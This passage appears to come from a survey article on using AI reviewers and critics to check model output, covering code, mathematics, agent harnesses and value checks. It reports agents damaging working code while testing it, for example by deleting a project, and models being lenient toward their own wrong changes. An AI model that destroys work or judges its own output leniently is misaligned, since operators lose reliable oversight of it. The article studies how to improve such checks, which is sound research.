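For contradictions, GPT-5.4's recall was 16 points higher than that of Claude in a new session. The request probably does not explain the gap, because Claude's recall was only 31% when it had the request in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Claude, which suggests the reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model. Song did not test the differences for individual error types and used only one model at each level of ability.

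Even GPT-5.4 missed nearly half of the planted contradictions. These were easier to catch in one respect than the broken refund promise in the Thursday reply, because both halves of each contradiction were in the work under review. A reviewer of the support reply would also have to check Monday's message.

Results also varied with the type of work. On code, Claude's review in a new session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On technical tutorials, the six arrangements with outside models scored 30.1% to 42.1%, and the four with Claude scored 17.4% to 24.5%. Song suggests that Claude better understands how its own code is meant to work, but reads a document with the same expectations it had when writing it. This explanation is a guess, and these differences are also untested, but a support reply is closer to a tutorial than to a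 program.

### Adding a second reviewer

An operator who runs two reviews could use the same model twice or two different models. Of 150 planted errors, one review by Claude in a new session matched 56 and one by GPT-5.4 matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude together matched 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22 points. In all four reviews, the model was given only the work.

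But a single GPT-5.4 review had already matched as many errors as two Claude reviews, so a better test of whether different models complement each other is to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That difference, about four percentage points, could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over two Claude reviews may come from using GPT-5.4, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of adding a different model from that of adding a better one.

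The headline figure of 56.7% also uses the best of Claude's three runs in new sessions, which matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all the runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the direction of the result is consistent, at least within this one set of work. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 errors to 87. All three models missed the remaining 63, as one would expect if models tend to miss the same things.

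Song also made the comparison on published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes in models' responses. A mixed pair detected only 0.5 percentage points more of the 649 faulty responses than two reviews by the same model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This result doesn't support the main one, but it doesn't contradict it either, because these reviewers date from early 2024 and had to judge whole responses instead of listing faults.

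Outside reviewers sometimes raised false alarms because they lacked information that the writer model is more likely to have. Song searched their 1,995 false alarms for keywords and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool connected with the writer model as nonexistent. An outside reviewer at the broadband company might reject a correct reply about the €9 plan because it has no information about the plan. Attaching the current price list would probably prevent that.

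The same model can find new errors when it is asked a different question. When Song used new sessions to check a draft of *Cross-Context Review*, the first reported 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that disagreed with the tables. A later session, told to concentrate on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The earlier review had checked the paper's numbers and structure, but not whether the cited authors were real. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the argument for giving each reviewer a specific check.

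### What happens after a rejection

Song's experiments stop at the list of faults, while Tanveer's follow each rejection through to the revised answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged all 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer saw the problem and the end of the solution, but not the correct answer. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised its answer once.

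| Outcome | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Answer rejected but left unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers after review | 52 + 9 − 3 = 58 | 52 + 12 − 0 = 64 | 52 + 0 − 0 = 52 |

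Self-review had by far the highest recall, but review by gpt-oss-20b led to more repairs with fewer than half as many rejections. Review by gpt-oss-20b gained a significant 12 points over no review (p = 0.0005), while self-review's gain of 6 points was not significant (p = 0.146). The difference in final scores between the two reviewers was not significant either (p = 0.238), so this experiment does not establish that cross-model review leads to more right answers than self-review. The difference in false rejections is much more certain, since self-review rejected a right answer that gpt-oss-20b accepted on 17 problems, and the reverse never happened.

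gpt-oss-20b rejected few answers partly because 16 of its 100 reviews hit a usage limit and returned nothing readable, and the software counted these as acceptances. This could hide false rejections as well as missed errors. But even if it would have rejected a right answer in all 16 cases, it would have 17 false rejections, one fewer than self-review.

Self-review did little damage because Flash-Lite usually ignored its own false rejections, keeping its answer after 15 of the 18. The other three times, it followed the critique and changed a right answer to a wrong one. In one case, the reviewer cited a theorem about circles that did not apply, and Flash-Lite changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. If it had followed all 18 critiques with the same result, it would have ended with 43 right answers, fewer than with no review. An operator who counts only damaged answers could therefore conclude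 that the reviewer is good when the writer is just ignoring its mistakes. The same reviews could then become harmful if the operator switched to a writer that follows critiques more often.

At the measured rates of repair and damage, self-review would break even for a writer that is right about 76% of the time and would harm a more accurate one. The formula gives no such limit for gpt-oss-20b, because it damaged none of the 52 right answers. But its true damage rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would put its break-even point at about 81%. Neither result shows that review would help a strong writer.

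Llama's reviews looked competent but didn't change any answers. In one, it restated the solution's argument in confident mathematical language and approved its answer of 6, when the right answer was 133. Its reviews doubled the tokens used per problem, from 668 to 1,353. Self-review raised the total to 2,207, and review by gpt-oss-20b raised it to 3,511. In both cases, each additional right answer took roughly 25,000 extra tokens.

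Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability determines which answers it rejects. The contrast with Llama supports this, but the one between self-review and gpt-oss-20b is harder to explain. The two reviewers come from different developers and probably differ in how well they check mathematics, so either difference could explain the advantage. Separating these explanations would require testing each model as both writer and reviewer.

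### Which model writes and which reviews

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two strong models review their own and each other's code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems published after the models' training data ended. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests checked whether that program was correct.

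| Writer | Right without review | Reviewer | Repairs | Damage | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | Claude | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude | 106 (91.4%) | Claude | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | 106 (91.4%) | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's programs. Self-review made no difference to Claude's programs, and review by GPT-5.5 made them significantly worse. No combination of writer and reviewer beat Claude working alone, so a team that can use Claude for these problems would do better to have it write the programs than review GPT-5.5's.

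Cross-model review was the best arrangement for GPT-5.5's programs and the worst for Claude's, so using a different model as the reviewer cannot by itself explain the results. Starting accuracy explains part of the difference, since Claude's drafts included 106 right programs that GPT-5.5 could damage and only 10 wrong ones that it could repair. But if GPT-5.5 had damaged and repaired Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, accuracy would have fallen only to about 90%. Instead, it damaged 12% of Claude's right programs, compared with 7% of its own, and repaired 30% of Claude's wrong programs, compared with 64% of its own. The difference in repair rates is uncertain because Claude had only 10 wrong programs, but it would be expected if Claude's remaining errors were harder.

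Xiang and colleagues read some of the revisions and found that helpful reviews tended to fix one flaw and keep the rest. In one harmful case, GPT-5.5 discarded a working method and wrote a new program around a different data structure, and the new program failed. The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer had to produce a whole program every time without first deciding whether the draft needed changes. The researchers propose adding that step. A support desk could do the same by asking the reviewer whether a draft needs changes before asking for new wording.

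One of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading GPT-5.5's answer, so the draft's logic may already have been right. Chen, Qu and Wang found the same effect in self-revision, but the selected examples don't show how often it happened here. Counting such cases would show how much of the 18-point gain came from better programming.

### Errors that survived the writer's own checks

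Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested reviewers on changes to real software projects rather than on the short, self-contained programs written for competition problems. Their coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. An agent submitted a change when it judged the work finished, usually after running tests it had written. Hidden tests then checked whether the change was correct.

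For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong changes by each of ten models and paired each with a correct change that the same model had made for the same request in another attempt. The ten models then reviewed all 2,180 changes. They were not told which model had written each change. They could write and run their own tests, with a limit of 60 model calls per review, but they did not have the hidden tests. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

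The table also shows how often a reviewer both rejected the wrong change in a pair and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
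| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Seven of the reviewers accepted almost every change, while the three GPT models rejected about half. GPT-6 Astra caught far more wrong changes than Claude Opus 5.5, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones and was barely better than chance at telling correct changes from wrong ones. A test that used only faulty code or reported only recall would have made it look like one of the best reviewers.

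The reviewers still did poorly when they could run code. They ran the code with tests they had written in at least 94% of reviews, but the wrong change failed those tests and the correct one passed in at most 13% of pairs. A model that misreads a request, or doesn't think of a particular case, will write tests with the same error or omission.

This sample was hard because it contained only errors that the writer had failed to notice before submitting. Some of the changes counted as wrong may also have been reasonable. Cuadron and Gupta used models to classify 4,787 failures in the main experiment and traced 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to the review experiment, a perfect reviewer would appear to accept 17% of wrong changes, far below the 77% to 95% that the lenient reviewers accepted.

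The most common cause of a chain's first failure was the agent breaking something that had worked before, often a feature it had built for an earlier request. This programming failure resembles the Thursday reply, which completes the current task but breaks a promise made on Monday. A reviewer that checks a change only against the current request has little reason to look for such damage.

The GPT models were much more lenient toward their own code, even though they reviewed it in a new session with no record of who wrote it. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected far fewer of their own correct changes. They may have favoured a familiar style, or may have read the request the same way when writing and reviewing. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller version of the same pattern. But an operator would not generally get a stricter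 review of a GPT model's code by choosing a reviewer from another family. All seven reviewers tested from other families accepted at least 77% of wrong changes overall, though they also rejected fewer than 8% of correct ones.

A reliable outside signal helped much more. After each failed request, the agents learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. This raised the average share of chains they completed from 51% to 59%. One message naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds of the bare failure message.

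Cuadron and Gupta also simulated false alarms by telling two GPT models that correct work had failed. The work stayed correct in about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Rejecting one correct change in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the outside signal but did not push completion below the level without it. A strict reviewer might therefore do less harm than one would expect from its false rejections, provided the writer is hard to mislead. But these false alarms came without reasons. A model reviewer usually gives one, and a specific wrong reason may be more persuasive. In Tanveer's experiment, every right answer that the writer changed in response to such a critique became wrong.

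## Comparisons inside working agents, with costs counted

Even a reviewer barely better than chance at telling right code from wrong, like those Cuadron and Gupta tested, could be useful if the writer can test each objection before acting on it. Its value depends on the whole harness, including when the review happens, what the reviewer can run and how much extra work its objections cause. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 designs that differ in these respects. They ran seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands into a computer, while in SWE-bench Verified it fixes reported problems in real software projects.

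### Four points at which to check

Two of the designs instruct the agent at the start to run its finished work instead of just rereading it. Three send reminders after an edit or every third turn, up to four times. Zhang and colleagues added reminders because agents seldom checked their work along the way. In ordinary runs, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognized check before the next edit. Luo and colleagues instead counted checks of a complete solution, and found that terminal agents almost always made them.

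Eight designs use completion gates, which stop an agent when it tries to finish. Some gates prompt it to inspect or run what it changed. Three reject the work with a message that automated verification found the task incomplete. No verification has taken place, so an agent gets this message even if its work is correct.

The other four designs use independent review. A separate critic, the cheap model Qwen3.7-Plus, starts in a fresh context with the task and access to the agent's workspace. It can run its own tests but is not allowed to change the work. If it objects, the agent receives the critic's findings and revises, and the harness accepts the revised work without another review.

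### One repair, from test to fix

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a regular expression, a text-search pattern, that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. The model MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern, tested it and declared the task finished.

The critic checked eight requirements. For one, it wrote the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and ran the pattern on it. The pattern should have matched the date but matched nothing, because it worked only when the address came first. The critic reported this failure and its cause. The agent's first fix didn't work, so it spent about ten more turns debugging, then saved a pattern that passed the official tests. In a run without review, the same model wrote a pattern that passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the official tests.

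The model also found this fault without a critic in another run, where the only feedback was a rejection gate's message that the task was incomplete. It ran 26 tests with no failures, then found the fault by trying a line with the date first, and fixed it. A critic could identify the fault directly, whereas an agent told only that something is wrong has to search for it, and may search even when nothing is wrong. After a rejection in the user's name, the median run continued for 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect the changes.

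### Accuracy and cost together

The table shows the average change across the seven models, in percentage points. In runs without added checking, the models solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. Costs are multiples of what those runs cost and include the critic and any revision.

| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench gain | SWE-bench cost |
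|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Gate that asks for a recheck, with an early trigger (1) | 4.8 | 1.13 | 4.1 | 1.20 |
| Gates that reject the work (3) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Independent review (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

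The four gates not in the table changed results by between −0.5 and +4.5 points. With an early trigger, the gate also opens when 80% of the time limit has passed, which leaves time for repairs.

On Terminal-Bench, the best review design gained 9.5 points and the best gate gained 6.0. On SWE-bench the gains were nearly equal, at 6.6 and 6.2, but the gate cost about 50% more than an ordinary run, while review added almost nothing to the cost. Comparing only the best designs slightly favors the gates, because there were eight gates and only four reviews. Averaged over all designs, review gained 7.7 points and gates 3.6 on Terminal-Bench, and 5.4 and 2.6 on SWE-bench.

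Review is cheap here partly because the critic's output costs $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max. The expensive model also runs again only if the critic objects, whereas a rejection gate always makes it run again. An operator that used its strongest model as the critic would pay considerably more for review.

Reminders offer the best value in this table. They raised Terminal-Bench scores by 3.5 to 5.4 points, while agents wrote 14% to 25% less text on average. An operator should probably try them before paying for a critic, although one of the three reminders slightly lowered accuracy on SWE-bench.

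The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Review raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's accuracy on SWE-bench by 13.8 to 20.7 points. Without that model, the ranking would reverse, with the best gate gaining 6.7 points on average and the best review design 4.8. Each model also made only about 85 attempts per benchmark under each design. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a change would be about 8 points for one model and 3 for the average of seven. The best review design's 3.5-point lead over the best gate on Terminal-Bench could therefore be due to chance, though the advantage of review designs as a group seems more reliable.

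The researchers also chose tasks that models had room to improve on, along with some that the models already solved consistently. The gains on an ordinary workload could well be smaller.

### Damage from checking

An agent that checks its own work can break it. In one task, an agent had to set up a server that publishes a website from two branches of a project. After a gate prompted Kimi to recheck its work, Kimi tested the server by publishing extra text, left the text there and failed the task. Qwen3.7-Max, which had instructions to test its work, deleted the project to prepare for another test, rebuilt it imperfectly and also failed. The critic's instructions forbid it to change the work, so its review avoids this risk, but the revision that follows does not.

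A correct objection can also come too late. On another task, the critic showed that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing the problem.

### Blinded ratings of visual work

Official tests can't measure whether a game plays well, so Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a brick-breaking game and an interactive 3D lamp. Raters from a company data team compared two versions made by the same model, one with a verification design and one without, and did not know which was which. The score is net preference, the percentage of comparisons a design won minus the percentage it lost.

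Initial instructions and reminders each scored −3.2, the early recheck gate scored 2.7, and the four review designs scored between 13.2 and 23.8. Most of review's advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, for which the review designs scored between 71 and 92. Without that model, the four designs would average between 3.6 and 12.7, still ahead but by a much smaller margin.

Of the three tests, this one is the closest to judging tone, since many different results would be acceptable. But the raters judged both whether the product worked and how it looked, and a critic can find a broken button more easily than a phrase that is slightly too cheerful.

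### What the critic should see

All four review designs gave the critic the task and the agent's changes. Two also gave it the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions.

| Critic receives | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | VisualBench net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | 5.9 and 6.9 | 5.1 and 6.6 | 21.2 and 23.8 |
| Task, changes and trajectory | 8.4 and 9.5 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 13.2 and 21.6 |

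Giving the critic the trajectory seemed to help on Terminal-Bench, but one of the designs without it started from a higher baseline, so the final accuracies differ by only 1.7 points on average. The trajectory did not help consistently on SWE-bench, and results were worse with it in the visual tests. It also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and changes by default, which seems right for this kind of work.

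On the coding benchmarks, the critic in both designs in each row had instructions to work only from the task's requirements. In one design, it also had instructions to treat each of the agent's claims as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. Neither design was consistently better. On VisualBench, the second score in each row is for a critic that was required to look at the rendered result. This requirement helped most when the critic also had the trajectory.

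A critic that didn't see the trajectory still had plenty of evidence, because it could open any file and run the program. For the broadband company's Thursday reply, the equivalent evidence is the draft, the customer conversation and access to the refund record. The company could leave out the agent's private reasoning, which may only pass the agent's assumptions on to the critic.

### More rounds or more critics

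Zhang and colleagues then tested one of the review designs on Terminal-Bench with more rounds or more critics. In each extra round, the critic sees its earlier findings and checks the revised work. With several critics, each reviews the same version without seeing the others' reviews, and the agent gets all their objections together.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
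| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first review raised accuracy by 5.9 points, and continuing to four rounds added about 3.5 more. Four critics did almost as well as four rounds for 19% less money, because the agent revised its work once instead of up to four times. The critics cost about $0.14 per attempt in both cases.

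Here, the work goes back if any one critic objects. In the probability example, this rule lowered accuracy because it also increased false rejections. A coding agent can partly guard against these by reproducing an alleged failure before changing anything, but a support agent has no such test when a critic calls a sentence insensitive.

A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%, a loss the averages don't show. With so few tasks, either change could be partly chance.

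### Fresh context, another model or better instructions

The experiment can't show whether the separate critic helped because it had a fresh context or because it was a different model from all seven writers. No design used a new session of the writer's own model as the critic.

The critic also had much longer instructions than any gate gave the agent. It had to list and weight every requirement, ask where a solution that looks right could still be wrong, and work out the expected result independently. No design gave this checklist to the agent that had done the work. The longer instructions are a serious alternative explanation, because when Huang and colleagues moved an instruction from Self-Refine's feedback prompt to its first prompt, a single pass beat the whole loop.

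The critic does not seem to need to come from a different developer. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the score of Qwen3.7-Max, a model from its own family, by 10.7 to 19.0 points. Extra computation cannot explain the critic's lead over the rejection gates, because the gates used more. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to test three other choices of critic with the same checklist: the agent itself in its original conversation, the same model in a new session, and several different models. Until then, an operator can reasonably copy the whole arrangement, but it would be premature to assume that the new session causes the improvement.

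### Critique that the writer ignores

A critic's findings help only if the writer uses them. In Tanveer's experiment, a writer protected its work by ignoring most of the false objections to it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a team that ignored most of the valid objections it received.

The systems, all built from one model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a solver answered it, and a reviewer accepted the answer or sent it back. In the open discussion, three peers criticized a shared answer and could submit it only when all three approved. An evaluator with reference answers marked each submission, and every system could retry after a failure except the one that gave a single answer.

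| System | Right at first submission | Right after any retries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Planner, solver and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Three peers | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

When the pipeline's reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the peers in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the pipeline's next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. It led to a repair in 5.1% of cases in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. In one case, the pipeline's reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

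When a reviewer wrongly objected to a correct answer, the pipeline also kept the answer more often than the peers did (92% versus 71% of the time).

When Yang and colleagues required the solver to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticism changed its answer only 17.5% of the time, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the rule by writing an acknowledgement without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working context gave a final accuracy of 86.3%.

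That last result fits the explanation less well than it first appears. This version was more accurate than the original pipeline, yet useful criticism changed its answer less often (22.7% of the time, which is still more than with forced acknowledgement). The discussion and the pipeline also have different rules, since peers in the discussion can't submit an answer until every objector approves. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise and much less influential, but the overall ranking of the systems changed. Uptake is worth measuring, but it doesn't determine which system performs best.

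At the first submission, before the evaluator gave any help, the three peers were right 21.8 points more often than a single answer but used about 34 times as many tokens. The comparison did not include a vote among 34 separate answers. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, and working together added at most about 2 points on the two easiest levels.

### Checking early or late

When several agents work in sequence, an early mistake can become harder to recognize with each handoff. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in financial research that passed through an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, all of them language models. In their example, a false figure for Boeing's costs becomes an 8.3% increase, then a sentence about supply chain problems. The reviewer, which has no source documents, approves it as sound analysis.

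GPT-4o, also without the sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors when it checked the original research, 60.4% after the analyst's step, 53.2% after the writer's and 50.9% at the end. This is good evidence that errors get harder to catch as other text builds on them.

The headline comparison is weaker. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each handoff. But no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it found, so the small difference between the first two figures can't be a benefit of checking. The experiment didn't include a final check followed by a revision. The checker was also a program that compared numbers with known reference values, so it was much more reliable than a model reviewer would be.

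After the first handoff, later checks caught almost no errors that the first check had missed. The first caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive. That calculation assumes the checks miss errors independently, but 23.1% of the errors got past all three. An operator who can afford only one check should put it at the first handoff and expect little from repeating it later.

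Corrections also lowered the reports' quality score, from 4.44 out of 5 with the final check to 3.93 with the checks at each handoff. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong number without using the right one, which left a gap in the report.

At the support desk, the first handoff might be a case summary that one model writes for another, so the first check should confirm that the summary includes Monday's refund promise.

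### One agent or several on the same budget

A team of agents uses more computation than one agent, so it may do better just because it has more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to see how often this matters. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results, usually by a vote. In data from Choi and colleagues, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of teams, so these counts don't show how often teams fail in general.

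The number of agents understates the cost of a debate, because every agent has to read the others' messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

separate answers. Five agents in three rounds make 15 calls, but if r is 0.2 they use as many tokens as 23 separate answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 multiple-choice questions. They were right 56.7% of the time, while a vote among 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time with about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so agreement after a debate is poor evidence that an answer is right.

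Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. They explain this with a result from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything one agent can see and M is the messages that a team produces from C, then

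I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from the context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does.

The inequality assumes that a single agent uses its whole context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when it doesn't. A reviewer could then help by pointing to a promise that the agent overlooked in a long conversation. The argument also doesn't cover a critic that runs a new test, as one did with the regular expression, because the test result was not in the original context.

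Results are more mixed on tasks that need tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving both the same total number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because its members could research different sources at once. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-like game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8%, and a team of independent agents scored only 17.0%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its steps on messages.

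Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls this a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in a reported 94% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but those tests used only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

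The rule seems to conflict with the harness study, where the models started at 55% and 71% on the same two benchmarks and still gained from a critic. The most likely reason is that the teams divided the work and the budget between agents, while in the harness study one agent kept the whole task and its full budget, and the critic added a test at the end. The evidence against teams therefore doesn't rule out using a reviewer, though a single reviewer may be enough. For automated code review, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) found that single agents were more cost-efficient than teams.

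Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication between agents can raise accuracy: they hold different evidence, they have an outside check, or they make different errors. The first can be hard to exploit. In a test where each of five Llama agents saw only part of the evidence, debate reached the right answer 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The agents seldom shared all their evidence with one another. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

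Stronger models would probably share evidence better, but a company that uses several specialised reviewers should still avoid splitting the evidence for a single check between them.

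## Checking outputs against written values

A model that reviews a reply against a company's values can have the whole standard in its prompt, whereas one that reviews an arithmetic answer can't look up the right answer. This makes the task similar to the logic problems on which self-review worked well. But people often disagree about whether a reply meets the standard. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people to rate replies against principles such as "Use gentle humor where culturally appropriate." Two raters agreed 80% to 85% of the time on whether a reply violated a principle.

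Recall and false rejection are therefore weaker evidence of a reviewer's accuracy here than in mathematics. They measure its agreement with a judge, usually another language model, which may misread a principle or choose one of several reasonable readings.

### Constitutional AI and the first moral corrections

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used critique against written principles to train a model. The model answered a request meant to elicit harmful content, criticized its answer against one randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model judged which of two answers better followed a principle, and those judgements guided further training. The finished model did not review its replies before users saw them. Kamoi and colleagues noted that the first prompt did not ask the model to avoid harm. This matters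 little for producing training examples, but it makes the rewritten answers poor evidence that reviewing an answer works better than writing a good prompt.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that models could reduce their own bias when simply told to, an ability now called moral self-correction. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical instruction: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The Anthropic researchers found the ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but by 2024 researchers had found it in a model with 3.8 billion.

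Most later experiments use two tests. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't identify which person did something, so the right answer is "unknown" and naming anyone counts as bias. In RealToxicity, the model completes a sentence whose start is often offensive, and a program scores the completion for toxicity.

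Part of what these experiments call self-correction happens before the model has an answer to review. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached the instruction to the original question in the first round. On BBQ, the model did best in that round and later rounds changed nothing, so the whole gain came from a better first prompt. Later rounds did help reduce toxicity, which levelled off after about six rounds on average.

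The same work offers a simple model of why the gains level off. Suppose the conversation x activates either a moral or an immoral "concept" c inside the model. The chance of a reply y is then

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x)·p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x)·p(immoral | x)

Once repeated instructions have brought p(moral | x) close to 1, another repetition can barely raise it. Real models surely have more than two such states, but the formula fits the flat curves. It also fits what happened when the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The model's internal state moved sharply toward toxicity each time, regardless of the earlier instructions.

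### Whether the correction is superficial

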